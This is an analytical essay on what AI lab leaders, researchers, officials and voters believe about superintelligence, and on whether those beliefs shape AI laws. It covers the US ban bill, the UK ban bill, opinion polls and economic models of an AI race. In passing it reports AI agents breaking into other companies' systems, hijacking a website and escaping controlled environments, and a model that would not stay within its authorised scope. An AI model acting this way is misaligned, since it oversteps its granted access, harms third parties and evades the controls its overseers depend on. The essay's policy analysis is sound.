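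Some critics also suspect that the leaders want rules that hurt their competitors. Critics close to the White House argue that new rules would protect the largest companies and raise costs for smaller ones, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also criticizes the evaluators. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and a contract that large gives Accenture an obvious reason to keep its client happy.

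The simplest form of the charge about competitors doesn't fit the proposals very well. OpenAI wants the rules to apply only to the few companies that build the most powerful models, and not to restrict open models. But the details could still favour the leaders. A fixed ceiling on capability would let slower companies catch up, since they could keep improving after the leader had to stop. A limit on the rate of progress would tend to keep companies in their current order. Amodei's waiting period limits the rate, and his safety thresholds work more like a ceiling, so which effect is stronger would depend on how legislators wrote the two rules.

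The best reply to both charges is that the companies have taken steps that cost them money. OpenAI paused training for more than two weeks in the summer, and in September paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it calls a "real competitive cost". Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

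Each of these is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and a company with no interest in superintelligence might have done the same to avoid lawsuits. A model that ignores its instructions is also a poor product. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) that Anthropic announced its delay in the same month that it released two new frontier models and sold its shares. It also reports that Anthropic had repeatedly warned investors it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, which counts a little in the company's favour.

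Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026 is weaker still. He called a listing that year "ill-advised" because of safety concerns, but a month earlier the company's finance chief had told staff that the company could list as early as 2027, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. He may therefore have given up very little by ruling out 2026.

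Other actions fit poorly with what the leaders say. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Mowshowitz finds that the laboratories have given evaluators some access but not the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI officials knew that rogue agents had hijacked a German website weeks before the public found out, which is hard to reconcile with the company's call for prompt incident reports. Musk registered xAI in the same month that he signed the letter asking for a pause.

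Lab leaders who race to build superintelligence may still be sincere about its risks, though. Someone who believes that it is dangerous and that a less careful rival will build it anyway has a reason to stay ahead, and Amodei has justified Anthropic's existence in roughly this way. But that belief is consistent with almost anything the company does, because restraint and speed could both be signs that it takes the danger seriously.

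Older statements are more useful, because the leaders made them before they had these companies to promote. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. So their fears are probably genuine. The rules they ask for deserve more suspicion, since OpenAI in particular has asked for both strict and light rules while professing much the same fear.

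### How the leaders compare with other experts

The largest survey of AI researchers comes from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023, it surveyed authors at leading conferences, and 2,778 answered, about 15% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the forecast in the 2022 survey.

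The survey's second question was when machines could fully automate every occupation. The date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for the first question. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The gap shows how much the wording matters, and it should reduce anyone's confidence in a single date, including the dates that laboratory leaders give.

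The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events) more recently, in April and May 2026, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

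These dates are about two decades later than Amodei's or Musk's. Different definitions explain some of the gap, since a system could do most of a laboratory's research and still be worse than a very good lawyer or teacher. The respondents also answered before the Hugging Face break-in and the acceleration that Amodei dates to that summer. Laboratory leaders have better information because they see unreleased models, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to found a company to build it. Neither the surveys nor the leaders' statements can show how much of the gap comes from better information and how much from who chooses to found these companies.

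The disagreement about risk is harder to explain away. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-term outcome, such as human extinction. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance, so an estimate like Musk's is above the median but common. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. Months of debate between the two groups barely changed either estimate.

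The researchers AI Impacts surveyed broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, a question legislators would have to answer under Amodei's proposals. The survey is from 2023, when Amodei himself thought a slowdown would achieve little. The superforecasters' low estimates are even older. The institute has since found reason to doubt some of its panels, writing in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

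## What do officials, legislators and voters believe about superintelligence?

Politicians have said much less than the leaders of AI labs about when superintelligence might arrive, and very few have given a numerical estimate of the risk. Researchers have to infer their beliefs from speeches, bills and survey answers, but speeches and bills usually have other purposes too, such as winning votes or responding to a rival government.

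### Heads of government and their ministers

Donald Trump uses the word "superintelligence" more than any other head of government. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he said the United States would "only encourage superintelligence", according to *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He said he preferred "super" because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Common Dreams concluded that he did not know the term already had a specific meaning, which is probably right, since he was using it for all AI.

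But the speech does show some of what he believes. He said AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he claimed a large lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. So he thinks AI matters enormously and that a rival could reach superintelligence first, but he did not suggest that people might lose control of it. The closest he has come is his remark in November, after meeting Xi Jinping, that AI "may be too super".

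Others in his administration have supported similar policies because of different beliefs. Vice-President JD Vance said on a New York Times podcast in May 2025 that he didn't know whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, because China might keep going. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that August that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, since no laboratory's model had improved itself fast enough to leave the others behind. The acceleration that laboratories reported in 2026 weakens Sacks's argument, which depends on how fast AI develops, but Vance's reason for not pausing would apply even if the danger were real.

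In Europe, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has publicly taken seriously both the risk of extinction from AI and the possibility that AI will soon approach human reasoning. In September 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, she quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. In May 2025 she told a budget conference that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. When campaigners asked for the evidence, the Commission pointed to remarks by technology executives, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, so her timeline partly repeated the laboratories' own. A group of scientists then asked her to retract the claim. Her colleague Henna Virkkunen, who enforces the Act, has been much more sceptical of those companies and has said their warnings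 of extinction could be marketing.

British prime ministers have been more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. Rishi Sunak said in October 2023 that in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could completely lose control of the kind of AI "sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'". He added that people did not need to lose sleep over it, and that Britain would not rush to regulate because it did not yet understand the technology well enough to write good laws. Andy Burnham gave a similar warning in November 2026, when he read out the AI Security Institute's letter to MPs, and he also did not propose a law for frontier developers.

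Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under human control but rarely about superintelligence. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control. Neither statement shows whether the leadership expects machines far more capable than people, since a government could also want control over factory robots, military systems or chatbots that discuss politics.

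### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He wrote the bill with Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and they introduced it three weeks later as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

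Sanders calls AI an existential threat to humanity. He told reporters that it could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and endanger democratic institutions and the financial system. His dislike of powerful companies also plays a part. His office's first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. He attacked oligarchs long before he worried about superintelligence, so the bill can't show how much each concern motivated him.

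Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence before introducing it. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI, and some would say it exists already. Their later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also include any system capable enough to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government, even if it performs poorly at most other tasks.

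The bill would do three main things:

- It would permanently ban superintelligence. No one could develop, deploy, acquire or distribute it.
- It would ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence.
- It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

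The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The EU uses the same threshold, and the FRONTIER Act's is ten times higher. The count includes integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, so a developer couldn't get under the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year.

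During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already released. A company could apparently keep offering an already released chatbot but could not improve it. If "modify" covers security fixes, the company could not make those either, even though the law is meant to promote safety.

After the pause, a developer would have to submit its plans before starting work and get final approval before public deployment. This licensing system would be much stricter than anything the EU or the American states require. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

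People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be barred from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and could also forfeit assets and intellectual property. The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

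### Would it ban today's AI?

The ban on precursors has attracted the most detailed criticism. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, says the bill lists six precursor traits and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The traits include a system's ability to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research, get round restrictions to hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

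The bill's sponsors said in their press release that AI models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier laboratories have today. It also cites a November report in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. People could argue about whether a doubling is "great" acceleration, but the bill would apply to a system that automates research either way.

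This criticism is persuasive about the wording. Given Anthropic's own figures on automated research and the break-in by OpenAI's agents, at least two companies would have trouble showing that their best models had none of the traits. Tom's Guide may also be right that the bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, because older or weaker ones might have none of the traits. Casar might answer that the bill is meant to halt such systems. The September release says it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI that replaces humans in developing new AI. The bill's title is therefore misleading, because people who think superintelligence is decades away might assume that the ban would do nothing until then, when the clause on precursors could apply to a company's current research from the first day.

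Reason also objects that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it, although Casar has called it a critical target. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. That bill would need a definition even more. Because almost every programmer at a laboratory now uses AI, legislators would have to decide how much of the work a person must do for the research to count as human.

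Other objections concern strategy. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a "more measured approach" was necessary. He wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, so people can fear superintelligence and still not support this bill.

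The bill also has supporters at AI labs, though they differ on how dangerous superintelligence is. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", while Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

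Neither version of the bill had left committee by early November. After the Democrats won both chambers, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor, said that a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should be at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, points out that these are separate requests. A member of Congress could want a federal regulator and still oppose the ban. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, and Trump would almost certainly veto it.

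### Other American proposals

An earlier bill, S. 2938, addressed superintelligence without banning it. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy within 90 days, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations, according to a summary by Congress Docket. The programme would test systems against sophisticated attempts to get round their safeguards, develop ways to contain them, and help Congress evaluate the risks of superintelligence and loss of human oversight. Hawley's sponsorship is evidence that concern about superintelligence is not confined to the left, and it predates the incidents of 2026.

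On the day Sanders announced his ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Although its name suggests great alarm, the bill would require almost nothing of developers. It would direct a federal standards agency to publish guidelines on deploying AI agents safely, and Common Dreams notes that these would be voluntary.

Ten House members from both parties also urged their leaders that month to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments (ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). Legislators can worry about such agents without expecting superintelligence, because the damage to Hugging Face had already happened. Some also have campaigns to consider, and the Los Angeles Times reported that possible 2028 presidential candidates were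 hurrying to publish AI plans in September.

### The UK bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The bill's wording is therefore better evidence of what campaigners believe than of what most MPs believe.

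Sobel's British bill defines superintelligence by its effect on human authority, whereas the first test in the American bill compares AI with human ability. The British definition doesn't require officials to measure whether a machine exceeds people across "most domains", which nobody knows how to do. But an official would have to judge, preferably before the system existed, whether people could still overrule it, and two experts who agreed about everything the system could do might still disagree about that. The American bill's second test, on disempowering humanity, has the same difficulty.

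Both bills also include controls on precursors to superintelligence. If superintelligence could defeat efforts to shut it down, a ban that applied only once it existed would come too late. A regulator has to intervene earlier, when the systems are less dangerous and more obviously useful, which is why the American bill covers present research. Any British ban would also have to either apply late or cover a broad range of systems.

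The House of Commons listed the bill for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November 2026. It had not become law by December. Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which a backbencher introduces without the government. Such bills very rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time. On the Fridays reserved for them, a single MP's objection can stop a bill that the House has not had time to debate. Sobel's bill also lacks the government's support. Narayan's point about Britain's shortage of data centres suggests that a British ban would change little at present, but it doesn't address the supporters' other aim, which is for Britain to press for a ban elsewhere.

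More British legislators have supported a less drastic proposal, binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, over 100 MPs and peers had backed a ControlAI campaign for such rules, roughly 7% of the more than 1,400 members of the two Houses. The rest may have disagreed, or may never have read the campaign's letter.

### What surveys of officials found

Surveys let officials answer privately. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and, after the release of ChatGPT, in 2023 (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to benefit innovation and infrastructure. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. A majority supported government oversight. Democrats supported it more consistently, while Republican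 support rose to a majority between the two surveys.

That shift came before any of the recent incidents and before Trump returned to office, so it may not reflect current views. It is also only indirect evidence of beliefs about superintelligence, because an official who worries about surveillance cameras may want strict AI rules without having any view on machines that escape human control. Local officials don't write federal law, though some of them later become state or national legislators.

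### What the public says

Five polls show how much public opinion depends on the question. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, polled Americans about superhuman AI, and YouGov polled British adults on the same subject for ControlAI. Gallup asked Americans to weigh safety against speed, while the Pew Research Center and Ipsos compared attitudes to AI in general across countries.

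| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64%: not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never. 5%: as fast as possible |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | A ban on "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | About 3,000 US adults | Safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
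| Pew, first half of 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | More concerned than excited: 50% in the United States, 16% in South Korea |
| Ipsos, spring 2024 | Adults in 32 countries | Whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | More benefits: 83% in China, 39% in the United States |

The 64% in the first result combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once someone had proved it safe, so it doesn't show 64% support for a ban. Altman could agree with the second group. Organisations that campaign for a ban commissioned the first two polls, and both asked about a technology that most respondents had probably thought about very little. Respondents also give up nothing by telling a pollster that something frightening should be illegal. Gallup's question is better because it mentions slower development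 as a downside, but few people would notice if development slowed.

The cross-national polls don't mention superintelligence, so a South Korean who is excited about AI may be thinking of a translation app. Ipsos also warns that its samples in countries such as China are more urban, educated and connected than the population, and people there may hesitate to criticise a technology that the state promotes. The gap of 34 percentage points between South Korea and the United States is still too large to dismiss. In Pew's survey, South Koreans are the least worried and Americans are among the most worried, yet South Korea has a binding law on frontier AI and the United States has no such law at the federal level.

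All five polls came before Anthropic's Mythos model and the agent break-ins of 2026, so public concern may now be higher.

### Exit polls and data centres

The midterm elections of November 2026 could have provided newer evidence, but exit pollsters asked voters about AI and data centres together. The results therefore can't distinguish a voter who fears that superintelligence will kill her children from one who is angry that a data centre has raised his electricity bill, since both would say they were worried. A voter who likes AI but doesn't want a noisy data centre next door could reasonably say either that they were worried or that they weren't.

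Local votes suggest that the second kind of worry was common. Voters around the country considered about 45 ballot measures on data centres and passed about 33 restrictive ones, according to Tom's Hardware figures that Landes cites. The main concerns were electricity and water bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These votes show that many people will oppose a large AI project near their homes, but someone who votes against a data centre may be happy for the company to build it in another state.

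Some politicians have deliberately linked data centers to the dangers of AI. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), that would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from those dangers. Campaigners can use the bill to appeal both to people who fear extinction and to people who fear higher utility bills, so even a voter who supports this specific bill might do so for either reason.

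## Do beliefs about superintelligence explain which rules a government adopts?

Two officials can agree that superintelligence is near and dangerous and still want opposite laws, because the laws they want also depend on their views of rival countries and on whether they think the rules would work. Knowing what officials believe about superintelligence may therefore not be enough to predict what their government requires.

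### How one belief supports opposite rules

The following inequality is an invented illustration, not a published model, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. Strict rules pay if

r × p × L > c + d × W

where:

- p is the chance of a catastrophe without the rules;
- L is the loss if it happens;
- r is the share of that risk the rules remove;
- c is what the rules cost in money and slower progress;
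- d is the added chance that a rival country takes the lead because of the rules;
- W is the loss if it does.

The left side is the expected loss that the rules avoid, and the right side is the expected loss they cause. If r = 0.4, p = 0.05, L = 1000, c = 5 and d = 0.1, the rules avoid an expected loss of 20. A government that sets W, the harm of coming second, at 100 expects the rules to cause a loss of 15, so it adopts them. A government that sets W at 200 expects a loss of 25, so it rejects them. The two governments agree about the chance of catastrophe, its size and how well the rules would work. They disagree only about how bad it would be to come second, and the decision changes at W = 150.

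Greater alarm about superintelligence does not necessarily bring the two governments closer to agreement. Suppose both decide that it will be ten times as consequential as they had thought, and multiply L and W by ten. The rules now prevent an expected loss of 200. The first government estimates that the rules would cause an expected loss of 105, so it supports them much more strongly than before. The second puts that loss at 205 and still rejects them.

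A higher p favours strict rules. With the original numbers, the second government would favour them once p passed 6.25%, well below the 10% to 20% that Elon Musk has given for human annihilation. But the other terms can cancel this effect. When Rishi Sunak said in 2023 that Britain didn't understand AI well enough to write good laws, he was in effect giving r a low value. At r = 0.2 the rules avoid a loss of only 10, and even the first government would reject them. An international agreement that binds the rival equally would bring d close to zero, and then both governments would want strict rules. A person can therefore consistently oppose a domestic pause and support a treaty.

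People also argue about the right-hand side directly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", its term for the view that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. The view depends on three premises: that a technical lead lasts, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri disputes the first by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads disappear that fast, a country loses little by coming second, so W is small. If good rules barely slow developers down, d is small too.

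Abiri shares the concern for national security but reaches the opposite conclusion from officials who cite it. However, the performance gap figure predates the acceleration that laboratories reported in 2026, and a lead might last longer if AI systems were building their own successors.

### A race and an economy without rivals

The inequality treats the chance of catastrophe as fixed, but a race could raise it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster.

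A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. It doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win and also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing its own choice alone. The probability of disaster there is

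1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ = 1, full enmity and two teams, the result is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it is zero. Every team in all three cases has the same belief about how powerful the first AI will be, and their choices range from complete safety to very little.

Enmity acts much like W in the inequality, except that here fear of a rival raises the danger for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

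They also found that the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. In the example with two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and it stays at 67% if each also knows the other's. Taken literally, this is an argument against laws that make developers publish what their AI systems can do, but the model has no regulator, and its teams can't make binding promises about safety, which published frameworks and audits are meant to make possible. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

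Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also assume a very powerful technology and conclude that caution is warranted. In their model of a single economy, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has adopted it may then be unable to switch back. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none will. For example, if people initially see a 10% chance that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would take ten years on average to arrive, then ten years without one would lower their estimate to about 4%.

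The best policy is to use the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. Unregulated companies may move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. If a government can't set such taxes, it may do better to ban the technology temporarily in the most dangerous sectors.

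Their most surprising result is that it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. The damage it could do grows with its abilities, and a short delay sacrifices little when later gains are so large. An official who accepted this would become more cautious as her expectations of AI rose. But the economy in the model has no foreign rival, which is like setting d to zero, and an official in a race might become less cautious instead.

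The model also concerns how widely people use a technology, so it supports the EU's rules on high-risk applications more directly than the EU's duties for developers. It assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they adopt the technology. In a 2025 model by the economist Joshua Gans, people learn by adopting it, which generally favours faster adoption, according to the literature review in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026).

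In Gan's own model, by contrast, different beliefs can support the same rule. A laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, and a regulator wants more of it to go to safety. In the main scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also slows capability research. These are scenario results, not forecasts, but they suggest that officials who disagree greatly about the danger could still agree on what a laboratory should do.

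A government could also adopt a rule because people disagree about the risks and it doesn't know whom to believe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) finds that a tax on expected harm falls short when people differ about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. It proposes that the regulator first decide whether an algorithm can go straight to release or needs a trial in a controlled setting, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

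In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock draw another conclusion from the belief that transformative AI is possible. They think it makes an overwhelming case for governments to do as much as they can to keep their options open, which is a different aim from imposing strict rules now or having none.

### Do beliefs differ between countries as the rules do?

Every government hears the laboratory leaders' warnings, so something local would have to explain why the warnings influence some governments more than others. The explanation could be where the laboratories are, how easily their leaders can reach ministers, or how ministers respond to what they say.

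Governments with AI laboratories in their territory don't consistently choose either binding or voluntary rules. Most of the best-known laboratories are American, and federal rules for them are mostly voluntary, but California, where several have their headquarters, has a binding law. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Britain has no law on frontier AI. Mistral is based in Paris, where the AI Act applies. China has many laboratories and requires an assessment before release. Having a laboratory nearby may persuade politicians that superintelligence is a serious prospect, but it also gives them a local company to protect, and nobody has separated the two effects.

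Laboratory leaders' access to governments doesn't explain much of the difference in rules either, because they have had it nearly everywhere. Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023 and met the British prime minister the same month. Amodei was among the executives who signed the accord with Trump in 2026, and the European Commission relied partly on laboratory leaders' remarks for its own timeline. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) reports that technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other industry. Yet the EU has the broadest binding rules for frontier models. Access might still matter because of what the leaders ask for, but public evidence on that is poor.

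How officials have received ideas about superintelligence is a more promising explanation, because officials differ in what they say about advanced AI. The table compares their statements with their governments' rules on catastrophic risk.

| Government | What officials have said or reportedly thought | Rules on catastrophic risk | Does more alarm go with stricter rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Von der Leyen took extinction risk seriously; Virkkunen suspects marketing | Binding | Yes for one, no for the other |
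| United Kingdom | Sunak and Burnham warned about loss of control | Voluntary | No |
| United States under Biden | Reportedly wanted to reach AGI before China | Reporting duty and export controls | Partly |
| United States under Trump | Whoever gets there first wins; little about loss of control | Mostly voluntary, with export controls | Yes |
| China | Most influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent | Mostly guidance | Yes, though its review of content before release is strict |

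The American rows rest partly on The Wire China's 2025 article about the supposed race to AGI. It reports that Biden's export controls on chips, and a rule limiting other countries' access to American technology, were partly meant to secure a lead in AGI. It found that the Trump administration was more sceptical about AGI at that time but just as committed to competing with China. Taking AGI seriously therefore led Biden's officials to restrict foreign buyers at least as firmly as domestic developers, who only had to report.

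The British case is the clearest evidence against a simple link between beliefs and rules, since neither Sunak nor Burnham followed his warning with a law for frontier developers. That may well be because Sunak doubted whether early rules would work and Burnham prefers an international agreement. But if an explanation can draw on beliefs about timelines, risk, the usefulness of rules and foreign rivals, some combination will fit almost any five governments after the fact.

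Fear of rivals doesn't fully explain the differences between countries either. According to Oleart and Flores Moleón, the Commission's 2025 action plan for AI also refers to a race in which Europe risks falling behind the United States and China, yet the EU kept its frontier duties. Von der Leyen's speech quoting the extinction statement can't have prompted the European Parliament to propose duties for foundation models, because the Parliament did so in June 2023, three months before the speech. Its members may already have had similar fears, but the risks they named in their text were much broader than extinction.

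Britain shows that alarm about advanced AI isn't enough to produce strict rules, and China shows that a government can require a review before release without such alarm. Alarm may still make strict rules somewhat more likely, but five cases are too few to tell.

### Britain before and after May 2023

Following one government over time avoids some of these problems, because its legal system and its place in the world change slowly. British policy is the best documented, thanks to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

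For years, British politicians' statements about advanced AI changed while policy stayed much the same. In 2018 a House of Lords committee, citing superintelligent machines as one example, wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues note that his interest did not immediately lead to policy. Both before and after the speech, British governments preferred to leave AI to existing regulators and to regulate its uses rather than the technology itself.

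The sequence in 2023 was different:

1. In March, four months after the release of ChatGPT, a government white paper put growth first and said it would be "premature" to regulate foundation models. The government then announced £100 million for a taskforce, mainly to give Britain its own AI capabilities.
2. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak. They discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. The extinction statement, which all three signed, came out on 30 May.
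3. In June, Sunak announced the summit. His government also turned the taskforce towards safety and put it under Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed the letter asking for a six-month pause.
4. In October, Sunak said developers should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not rush to regulate.
5. In November, alongside the summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

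The release of ChatGPT can't fully explain the government's turn towards safety, because the white paper came after it and still put growth ahead of the new risks. The turn came between March and June, when the warnings multiplied and laboratory leaders met Sunak. They suggested a summit, and within weeks the government was planning one. No other episode gives such good evidence that laboratory leaders influenced a government.

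The evidence has several weaknesses. Ritchie and colleagues base their description of the meeting on a press account published the following year, not on minutes. Official lists of British ministers' meetings wouldn't establish what happened there either, because they typically give only the participants and a few words about the purpose. The idea of a summit also predates the meeting, since the Lords committee that dismissed superintelligence in 2018 had proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI.

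In the same weeks, Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and members of both Houses of Parliament called the government's plans inadequate. Sunak could therefore have become worried without meeting anyone. He also had a reason to host a summit even if he was not worried, since he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation" while the government was looking for a role outside the EU.

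The leaders' warnings therefore probably helped bring about the summit and the testing institute, though it is impossible to say how much. They did not lead to a law. In February 2024 the government accepted that all countries would eventually want some mandatory rules for the most capable systems, but it kept its existing approach.

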